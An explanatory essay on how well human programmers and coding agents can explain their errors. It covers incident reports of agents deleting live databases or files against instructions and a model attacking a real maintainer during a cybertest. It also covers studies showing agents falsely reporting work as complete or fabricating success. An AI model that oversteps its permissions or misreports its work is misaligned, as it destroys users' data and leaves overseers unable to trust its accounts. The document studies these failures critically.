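# Can a language model explain its errors? Accountability and transparency of human programmers and AI models

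## What it means to explain an error

Explaining a software error means saying what went wrong in a program and how the fault got there. For most of the history of computing, code had a human author whom colleagues could ask about it. Much code now comes from language models, which are programs that generate text, including code, after training on very large collections of it. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own to complete a programming task. If someone asks a coding agent why it wrote a faulty line, it will give reasons that are usually fluent and often sensible. Those reasons may or may not describe what produced the line, and people who investigate failures need to know whether they do. They also need to know who is responsible for the damage when the code was written by software.

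### A double charge

Consider an invented case. A company sells subscriptions in several countries and charges each customer's card once a month, on a due date in the customer's own calendar. The billing program runs twice a day, at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC (the worldwide reference time, which matches London's in winter). The extra run exists to retry cards that failed earlier, so the program has to skip anyone who has already paid. The lines that matter, in the programming language Python, are these:

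```
today = datetime.now(customer.zone).date()
if today == customer.due_date and last_charge.date() != today:
    charge(customer)
```

The bug is in `last_charge.date()`. The database stores the time of each charge in UTC, but `today` is the date in the customer's time zone. A customer in Tokyo, nine hours ahead of UTC, might have a payment due on 5 March. At 18:00 UTC on 4 March, it is 03:00 on 5 March in Tokyo, so the program charges the card and the database records a charge on 4 March. Twelve hours later, it is still 5 March in Tokyo. The program compares that date with the recorded 4 March, finds no match and charges the card again. The company's tests passed, but they used only London customers, who are charged once.

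Bugs like this are ordinary. *It's About Time*, a study of 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects, found that time-zone mistakes were the most common contributing factor. The root cause was often a misunderstanding of how a software library behaves, and most fixes were simple changes to a few lines. The fix here is `last_charge.astimezone(customer.zone).date()`, which converts the stored time to the customer's time zone before taking the date.

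Either a programmer or a coding agent could have written these exact lines. In both cases, people will ask what is wrong in the code, why its author wrote it that way, and who is accountable for it.

Anyone can settle what is wrong in the code by running it. An engineer creates a test customer in Tokyo, sets the clock to the two run times and counts two charges. She changes the one expression, runs the test again and counts one. It makes no difference whether the idea came from the programmer, the agent or a stranger on a forum. (The test does not rule out other time-zone bugs elsewhere, but that is a limit on testing, whoever does the explaining.)

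There is no such test for why the author wrote the code that way. "I assumed the database stored local time" is a claim about what happened in the programmer's head or inside a neural network, and the three lines look the same whether the claim is true or false. Who must answer for the double charge is a question of accountability, which means having to explain and justify conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The candidates include the programmer, the colleague who approved the change, the company that sent the bills and, if an agent wrote the code, the firm that trained the model, but the three lines do not show which of them is accountable.

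### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists often sort human errors by what the person intended. In the scheme James Reason sets out in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, an error is a slip if the person's actions did not go as planned, or a lapse if the cause was a failure of memory. It is a mistake if the actions went as planned but the plan was inadequate to reach the goal. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need an adjusted one, has made a mistake. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) gives a typo in the source code as an example of a slip and a badly designed algorithm as an example of a mistake.

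The error in the billing line could be a slip or a mistake. The programmer may have known that the database stores UTC, meant to convert the times, and left the conversion out when her phone rang. Or she may have believed that the stored times were local and written exactly what she meant. Teaching her that the database stores UTC would prevent a repeat of the mistake but not of the slip, which she would have made despite knowing this.

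A programmer might sort a list in the wrong order because she forgot what the specification called for or because she misunderstood the sorting algorithm. Her colleagues can't tell which from the finished code. Ko and Myers (2003), who give this example in *Development and Evaluation of a Model of Programming Errors*, looked for the causes of errors by watching seven programmers work in Alice, a system for programming 3D scenes, for 895 minutes in all. They asked the programmers to think aloud, and questioned them about intentions that were not apparent. They traced 102 errors to 159 "breakdowns", which are problems of knowledge, attention or strategy, and found the three in similar proportions. They used talk and video as well as code in this analysis. Auditors of spreadsheets have the same difficulty, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), because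 errors of planning and memory happen off the spreadsheet and probably leave few traces in it.

A person's own report can also be true but incomplete. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes setting out for the fish store, following the almost identical and much more familiar route home, and arriving there without fish. Norman argues that most slips have several causes at once. For the billing line, these might be the phone call, a variable name without "utc", and a habit from earlier projects in a single time zone. The size of the damage doesn't indicate the cause either. Reason warns that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a huge blunder caused a fatal accident when the cause was an ordinary absent-minded slip.

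### How a language model writes code

A language model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its input is all the text so far, including the request, the files the agent has opened and the code already written. A neural network uses this input to compute a probability for every token that could come next, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software around the network picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Writing a long program takes thousands of these steps.

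The probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. Further training favours outputs that people or automatic tests rate highly. Engineers don't enter the weights by hand or write a rule about time zones.

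Suppose the agent has just written `last_charge.` and the network gives a probability of 0.6 to `date` as the next token and 0.3 to the token that begins `astimezone`. The agent samples `date`, which introduces the bug. On another run it might have sampled the other token, so chance is part of the explanation. The rest is whatever produced those probabilities. An engineer who has the weights can repeat the calculation, but she will find an enormous number of multiplications, none of them labelled as relating to time zones. People designed Python to be readable, but nobody designed the computation that chose the code, so she can't read that computation as she can read the code.

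In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that ordinary software does things because a human specifically programmed them in. Amodei writes that nobody can say at a precise level why a generative model chooses certain words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei takes from a colleague, Chris Olah. Researchers can already identify some of the internal machinery, so these systems are not completely opaque.

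The terms "slip" and "mistake" are hard to apply to a coding agent because both describe an action in relation to a plan. Agents often write a plan first. If the plan includes converting stored times to the customer's time zone and the code omits the conversion, the error looks like a slip. If the plan wrongly treats the stored times as local, the error looks like a mistake. But the plan is also generated text, and saying that it guided the code is another claim about a hidden process. If the agent wrote no plan, an investigator has nothing readable to compare the line of code with.

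### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the engineer asks both authors about `last_charge.date()`, and both reply that they assumed the database stored local time. Each reply is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an output produced after the output. The term covers accounts produced by any method, including scores that a separate program computes. The agent's reply is also a self-explanation, which is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also count the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, as a self-explanation. Its tokens become part of the input for every later token, so it can affect the answer, which an account written afterwards cannot do. It may still omit other things that affected the answer.

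*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the process that led to the output. The agent's reply is plausible because programmers often make the assumption it describes. It is faithful only if something in the network equivalent to that assumption helped produce the token `date`. Perhaps the training text contained `.date() != today` thousands of times, mostly in programs for a single time zone, and the network would have reproduced that pattern whatever it had picked up about this database.

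Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, as when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. In the billing case the harm is smaller. The team adds a note about UTC to the agent's instructions and considers the matter closed, but may not have fixed anything.

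Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can give a wrong answer along with an explanation that faithfully reflects the reasoning behind it. This is the best outcome for someone investigating an error, because the explanation accurately reports the false assumption that led to the answer. Faithfulness comes in degrees. Since any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg propose that researchers ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

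Sarkar (2024) takes a stronger position in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, arguing that a request for an explanation starts another run of next-token prediction. If that run has no access to information about how the earlier output arose, the explanation can reflect it only by luck. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether the new run lacks that access. The network processes the earlier text again when it writes the explanation, and researchers have to measure whether the numbers it computes along the way carry usable information about its earlier computation.

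Sarkar also distinguishes explaining a spreadsheet formula that a model has generated from explaining how the model generated it, and thinks that explaining the formula matters far more to the user. The same is true of the billing program. An agent may correctly explain why the code charges Tokyo customers twice, and the engineer can check that explanation by running the code, even if the agent's account of its own assumptions is worthless.

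It would be unfair to demand more of the agent than of the programmer. Sarkar observes that people rarely explain their conduct by describing low-level psychology or neurons, and that everyday explanations succeed anyway. The programmer's answer offers a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. If she had known about UTC, she would have converted the time. The engineer can test the same claim about the agent. She adds a sentence to the request stating that the database stores UTC, runs the task a hundred times with it and a hundred times without, and counts the bugs. If the bug is just as common with the sentence, the agent's explanation is probably wrong. If the bug disappears, that is some support for the explanation but not proof, because the word "UTC" might make `astimezone` more likely whatever the original cause was.

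### Opacity, secrecy and accountability

An opaque system, or black box, is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal process they cannot readily follow. Secrecy is a different obstacle, in which someone has the information and withholds it. A company may keep its billing code secret even though any competent programmer could follow it. Some AI developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but the models remain opaque. A court order that forces a developer to disclose a network's weights would not make its computation understandable either.

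People use "transparency" for the remedy to either problem, but the research literature tends to use the word more narrowly. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes a usage in which transparency concerns how a model functions internally, while post-hoc interpretation concerns how the model behaved and why. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treats the two as competing notions of what makes a model interpretable. Neither amounts to accountability. The company could publish its code and every record of the agent's work and still refuse refunds if nobody had the power to make it pay. A regulator could also force it to refund the Tokyo customers without anyone learning why the agent wrote `date`. The reasons still matter when someone has to decide whether a person was careless.

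### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Incident reports and postmortems (written investigations of a failure, its causes and the changes made afterwards) describe what broke and how the people involved account for it, but they contain only what the writers chose to include. A log, the stored record of what an agent read, wrote and ran, lets an investigator compare the agent's explanation with its actions, for instance by checking whether it ever opened the file that documents UTC. Psychological experiments provide a human baseline, which is needed because the programmer may also be wrong about her own reasons. In experiments on models, researchers change something in the input, confirm that the output changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the change. This method is better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful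 ones. Other researchers compute explanations from outside the model, and mathematicians have proved limits on what some of these methods can do. Measurements of activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, give the most direct evidence of the hidden process, because researchers can alter those numbers and see how the output changes. Training studies test whether a model's reports about itself can become more accurate. Philosophical argument and law address who must answer for the double charge, because measurements of the network cannot settle that question by themselves.

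## Incident reports: data deleted by an engineer and by AI agents

Engineers and coding agents have both destroyed data by running a valid command against the wrong target. Four such cases have public accounts detailed enough to compare. An engineer at the software company GitLab caused the first in 2017, and coding agents caused the other three in 2025 and 2026.

### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. In 2017 the site depended on one main database server, db1. A second server, db2, held a continuously updated copy in case db1 failed. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), a surge of load that evening, partly from spam, left db2 so far behind that the updating stopped. To restart it, engineers had to empty the data directory on db2 and copy everything again from db1.

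One of them did this, but the copying program hung without any useful message. The team changed some settings and restarted the database, but the program still hung. At about 23:30 UTC an engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files in db2's directory. He meant to empty it again but ran the command on db1 instead. According to GitLab's first notice of the incident, he realized this within a second or two and stopped the deletion, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes were left.

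The engineer made two errors. He thought leftover files were causing the problem, but the copying program normally waits in silence until the main server starts sending data. A colleague who wasn't around that night knew this, but neither GitLab's operating instructions nor the program's official documentation made it clear. In Reason's terms this was a mistake, since the plan would have failed even on the right machine. Running the command on db1 looks more like a slip, because he meant to empty db2. GitLab's list of repairs included better documentation, which might have prevented the mistake, and a clearer label on the screen, which might have prevented the slip.

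GitLab's nightly backups had also failed. The backup program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6, so the program stopped with an error every time and the storage folder was empty. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked a required signature. GitLab had never switched on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough. The company recovered most of the data from a snapshot the same engineer had taken by hand for an unrelated test about six hours before the deletion. Copying it back from slow disks took around 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it had permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, but the code itself was stored elsewhere and survived.

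Nobody can observe which server the engineer thought he was on, but his actions fit the account. The team had already emptied db2 once that night in a standard repair, and he stopped the command as soon as he noticed the server's name. Someone who knew he was on db1 would have had no reason to run the command or to stop it at that point.

GitLab did not explain in its postmortem how the engineer came to be on db1. It used a method called "The 5 Whys", in which investigators keep asking why about each answer. The first answer is that someone removed the directory by accident. The next question is why the directory needed removing, and the later answers trace this to the stalled copying, then to the load on the database, and finally to a troll who had reported a GitLab employee for abuse. None of the questions is about how the engineer mistook one server for another. The questions about the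 backups end with the finding that nobody was responsible for testing them. GitLab decided to assign an owner for the durability of its data, began taking hourly snapshots, and planned automatic tests of its backups.

GitLab's chief executive apologised personally. The engineer had put his own name in the working notes and didn't mind it being public, but the company decided to redact names in future because other engineers might object.

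### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. The agent deleted the live database although he had declared a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

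When Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment", had "panicked" and had run database commands without permission, according to screenshots quoted by Tom's Hardware. Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent also said it saw an empty database and assumed its command would be safe. If the session log contains a query that returned no records just before the command, the database did look empty to the agent, but no log entry could confirm that it panicked.

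The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in a blog post. Replit's beginner's guide, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback feature that reversed database changes. The false statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had accepted it and given up. He repeated it in public for a while, and Analytics India Magazine printed it as fact. The magazine added that the agent's own logs confirmed an "irreversible deletion", which they can't have done, since the data was recovered.

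The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry lists further misconduct, including invented test results and fake data, but qualifies all of it with "reportedly". Masad offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback feature.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), an AI agent deleted the company's live database with one request to Railway, which hosted it. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made the model but not Cursor.

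The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, described the event in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a separate test environment, when it found login details that did not match. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to clear the mismatch. The volume held the live database. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.

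Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. Its reply began with a rule against guessing. The agent then said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. It wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presents this reply as the agent's testimony against itself.

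Much of the reply is probably true, but it is weaker evidence than Crane suggests. Crane could confirm from his own request that he hadn't asked for a deletion, and from the session log that the agent never opened the documentation. The statement that the model guessed about staging is a claim about what led it to send the request. Reasoning text written before the request would have been some evidence for that claim, but Crane published the command and the later reply instead. A model that had never worked on PocketOS could have written most of that reply after reading the rules and the command, because comparing the two makes the violations obvious.

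Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway responded in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed the request, that the token was on the user's machine, and that it had access to the whole account, but he disputed two of Crane's claims. Crane had written that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that were available, while conceding that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane had also written that the backups were deleted with the volume, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that Railway recovered everything. Railway has an interest in presenting the incident favorably, but Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

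So the human account was wrong on the point that mattered most to customers. Crane wrote it some 30 hours after the deletion, before the data was recovered, and relied on Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that Saturday helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, and Railway has since extended this to every other way of requesting a deletion, including the one the agent used.

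Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something else, but this explanation is no better supported than the agent's own. He also argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. The GitLab engineer did stop, but an agent in another widely reported case seems to have stopped too.

### 48,000 files, September 2026

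That case rests on one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. More detail appears in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian article that retells Fadilpašić's report *'I broke something'* (2026).

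The developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project without changing the original files. The old test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. A cleanup program should delete the junction and leave the folder it points to intact. The cleanup script instead treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the developer's working files and deleted those files. In total, it deleted about 55,550 files, of which the agent was supposed to delete roughly 7,300. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the script itself.

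The script also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of its files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, and wrote "I broke something". If the developer's account is right, this report was prompt and accurate.

Anyone who has the script could check the explanation about junctions by running the script on a test folder that contains a junction. This would show how the files disappeared, just as a test customer in Tokyo shows why the billing program charges twice. It would not show why the model wrote a script that did not check for junctions.

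The number of articles about this case adds little to the evidence, because SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA both cite TechRadar, which relied on the Reddit post. An earlier report shows how a sincere user can get the cause wrong. In March 2026 a programmer reported that Claude Code was wiping out unsaved work in a repository every ten minutes, and supported this with more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, called the evidence thorough and repeated the conclusion as fact. The programmer later found that a tool they had built and left running, not Claude Code, was wiping out the work.

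### Comparing the explanations

| | GitLab, 2017 | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the explanation | The company, drawing on its engineers | The agent, in chats that Lemkin posted | The agent, when Crane asked; also Crane and Railway | One developer on Reddit; the agent reported the damage |
| What logs or other parties confirm | Deletion on db1 and failed backups, from the company's own investigation | The deletion, confirmed by Replit's chief executive | The request and the token's broad access, confirmed by Railway | Nothing independent of the developer |
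| What was false | The engineer's theory about leftover files | The agent's statement that rollback was impossible | Crane's statement that the backups were gone | Nothing shown to be false |
| What nobody can check from the published evidence | Why the engineer took db1 for db2 | Whether anything like panic affected the agent | Whether the agent assumed that only staging was at risk | Why the agent's script did not check for junctions |
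| Who bore the loss | GitLab's users, some permanently | Lemkin, until the rollback | Rental companies and PocketOS, until the recovery | The developer |
| What changed | Clearer server labels, hourly snapshots, an owner for data durability | Separate databases, better rollback | A 48-hour undo for every deletion | Other users advised keeping remote copies |

The agents' accounts of what they did can be accurate because the commands and their results are part of the text the model processes when it writes the account. It can read them much as an engineer would. Willison (2025) reproduces an example in which Claude examined a user's log after Claude Code had wiped most of a Mac. Claude picked out the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deletes everything it lists, and pointed out that the `~/` at the end stands for the user's entire home directory. Any reader can verify this.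 Claude also wrote that the agent had included `~/` "accidentally", but the log can't confirm why the agent included it.

An agent with access to its log may still give a false account, even of what happened. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action, and that the company had no satisfying explanation for the agent's conduct. Studies that compare many agents' reports with their logs give a better idea of how common false accounts are.

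An engineer's account of his reasons is also fallible, because memory and hindsight can distort it. But GitLab's investigators knew a good deal about how people end up typing commands into the wrong window, and could use that knowledge when questioning the engineer. Nobody has comparable everyday knowledge of what makes a language model delete a volume. When an agent uses a word like "panicked", readers understand it in the human sense, but nothing in the published chats shows that a comparable process occurred in the model.

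Most of the repairs in these cases work regardless of why the error happened. A 48-hour undo protects customers from a confused engineer as well as from an agent. The reason matters when someone has to decide what to tell the agent next, or whether to trust it with another job. The agent at PocketOS broke written rules against destructive actions. Adding a sentence about how Railway's volumes work might prevent a repeat if the agent mistook the volume for a test volume, but will probably do little if it tends to disregard such rules whenever a quick fix is available.

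### Running the situation again

When an agent deletes data, investigators can replay the incident to try to find out which of these explanations is right. They give the same model the stored text from just before the deletion, including the instructions, files and command results, but use a simulated Railway so that no more data is lost. They can then change one thing and count the errors over many runs, as the engineer did with the sentence about UTC. Here, they could add a sentence saying that the volume holds live data to test the agent's claim that it misjudged the volume.

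GitLab could not do this with its engineer. He already knew what happened after 23:30 on 31 January, and a colleague who took his place in a drill would have different habits and knowledge.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used replay after a serious incident of its own. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access by design, and the test ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept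 it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm followed.

One possible explanation was that the model took the maintainer for part of the simulation. The logs alone were not enough to confirm or rule this out, and in August AISI said they gave "a mixed picture" of what the agent had believed. Researchers at the institute then built simulated versions of the original test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If the model attacked because it sincerely believed this, it should have held back wherever it could tell that the people were real. But it frequently attacked even in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

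This counts against the model's stated reason but doesn't rule it out, because the model may compute something different when asked a direct question than it does during a long task. Still, an investigator with only the original logs could not have made the comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

Replay needs many runs, because a single run can easily mislead. Suppose an agent misbehaves in nine runs out of 43, or about 21% of the time. An investigator changes one sentence in its instructions, runs the task five times and sees no misbehaviour. Even if the change had no effect, she would get this result with probability (34/43)⁵, or about 31%. She also needs the full log, the same version of the model, and a simulation close enough to the original that the model responds in the same way.

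### Selection and missing rates

Even a perfect explanation of one deletion would not show how often agents delete things they shouldn't. Estimating that also requires a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong, and the only such count in the four accounts is the ten successful jobs that preceded the loss of the 48,000 files. The cases also can't show whether agents are more careless than engineers, because companies have little reason to announce that an employee deleted something and restored it ten minutes later. GitLab was unusual in publishing its working notes during the outage and streaming the recovery live on YouTube.

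Comparing several incidents can reveal shared conditions that a single report could not establish. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given the agent full access to the computer without protective restrictions, and the model had tried to change the setting that stores the home directory's location to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the home directory by mistake. Users cannot judge from these few reports how risky full access without these restrictions is, because many people may have used it without losing anything.

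A developer can search its own records for the missing cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts that included a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful incident rate, because the total includes a great many sessions in which the model could not reach an outside system.

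Selection also affects which explanations the public reads. Headlines about PocketOS and the 48,000 files quoted the agents' replies, "I violated every principle I was given" and "I broke something". If an agent had deleted a folder and accurately reported that its script contained a wrong path, its reply would have made a much weaker headline.

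## Work logs: what coding agents report about their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report of what it changed and tested. Suppose the agent that wrote the billing program reported that it had tested charges for customers in every country, but its log contained only tests with London customers. Anyone who compared the report with the log could see that the report was false. Researchers have made this comparison for many sessions.

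### Breakdowns that developers noticed

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on real projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find breakdowns, where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In a second pass, the model discarded almost half of the candidates because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be real breakdowns.

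In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. One developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column called `extra_ips`.

The 22.58% is a share of detected breakdowns, not of sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, which would cover only about 18% of the sessions even if each had happened in a different one. But the researchers counted a misreport only if the developer noticed it and objected in the chat, so the count leaves out cases where the developer believed a false report or fixed the code without mentioning it.

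Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns per developer message fell, while the share that involved misreporting grew. Misreports per message could still have fallen. For example, if breakdowns fell from 10 to 5 per hundred messages and the share of misreports rose from 20% to 25%, misreports would fall from 2 to 1.25 per hundred messages. A change in the mix of tools may explain some of the rise in that share. Misreports made up 26.66% of breakdowns in command-line tools, which had more of their sessions late in the period, and 20.36% in code editors. The rise was not statistically significant within either group alone.

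Tang and colleagues could see how a breakdown of any kind was resolved in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The method probably undercounts self-correction, because errors that an agent caught before anyone objected would not appear in the data.

The logs were less informative about the causes of misreports. In over a quarter of the misreports, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not. But nearly half of the causes the researchers assigned (48.17%) were "cannot determine".

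### How many reports contain a false claim

To estimate how often reports are wrong, researchers have to sample them whether or not anyone complained. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* with 435 reports, each from a different session in one of the two collections that Tang's team had used. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported, and 100 of these contained more than one. They call such claims "unfaithful", meaning only that the log does not support them. They warn against applying the figure to the whole collection, which itself comes only from developers who chose to publish their logs.

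Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 claims that developers had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. In 69.3% of these, the agent had done some real work but overstated what it had achieved. One agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The new version had not started, so the agent's health check had passed on the previous one. Another agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program that would normally run it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plug-in should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

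About one claim in eight was a faulty technical explanation. For instance, an agent working on an audio player reported that there was no sound because one component did not carry audio data. An earlier assessment in the same session had listed this as a possibility, but no test had isolated that component. The agent presented a guess as a finding, so a reader would see no need to check it.

Newer models also misreport their work, at least on demanding tasks. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and say how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the model to process at once. The researchers leniently counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the log, yet agents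 left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users at least knew about the gap. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work.

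None of these studies measured human programmers doing the same work. Programmers also say a task is finished when it isn't, but the studies can't show whether agents do this more often. A fair comparison would need a log of everything the programmers ran and the messages they sent about it.

### When a run can no longer be saved

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined runs one step at a time to study how failures develop. In each step, the agent writes some reasoning and runs a command. The runs came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks graded by automatic tests at the end. The researchers combined seven models with three agent programs and collected 1,184 failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then reviewed the run and decided the final labels.

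Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps, and three moments were marked in each. The decisive error, which determined the eventual failure, came at a median of step 7. The point after which the agent never recovered came at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16. In 39% of failed runs, the agent had no chance to recover after the decisive error, while in 239 runs it had more than ten steps to do so.

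In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find a repository and move into the folder containing it. The search apparently found nothing, so the command left the agent in the folder `/app` and printed no error. The agent carried on as if it were in the repository. Zhao and colleagues mark this as the decisive error. At step 6, the agent began to set up the site in `/app`, which they mark as the point of no recovery. It wrote all the pages there over the next 16 steps without any error message. At step 23, it tried to add them to the repository, and Git returned an error because `/app` was not a repository.

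"No recovery" means only that this agent did not recover. As far as the published steps show, it could still have found or created a repository at step 23 and moved the pages into it. The first visible sign may also have come earlier, at step 6, when the agent ran two Git commands. Git normally prints an error when it runs outside a repository, but the published log shows no output from either command.

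The researchers also classified the causes of the decisive errors. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In 32.8%, it lacked the necessary knowledge or ability, and in 9.4%, something outside its control interfered. The most common single cause (30.7%) was acting on an assumption without checking it, as in the website run. In Reason's terms, an unchecked assumption looks like a mistake and a forgotten requirement looks like a lapse. But the annotators inferred these causes from the agent's commands and written reasoning, not from measurements inside the model.

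In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with made-up evidence. In 84% of the runs with such fabrication, it began at or after the point of no recovery. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate success in response to failure and that the fabrication does not cause the failure. The timing fits this conclusion. However, the annotators knew how each run ended, and seeing an agent invent results may have influenced where they placed the point of no recovery.

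Errors were common in successful runs too, and agents recovered from at least one in 71% of those runs. Among runs where agents received error messages or other signs of trouble, they responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs. They did so before the point of no recovery in only 37% of the failed runs.

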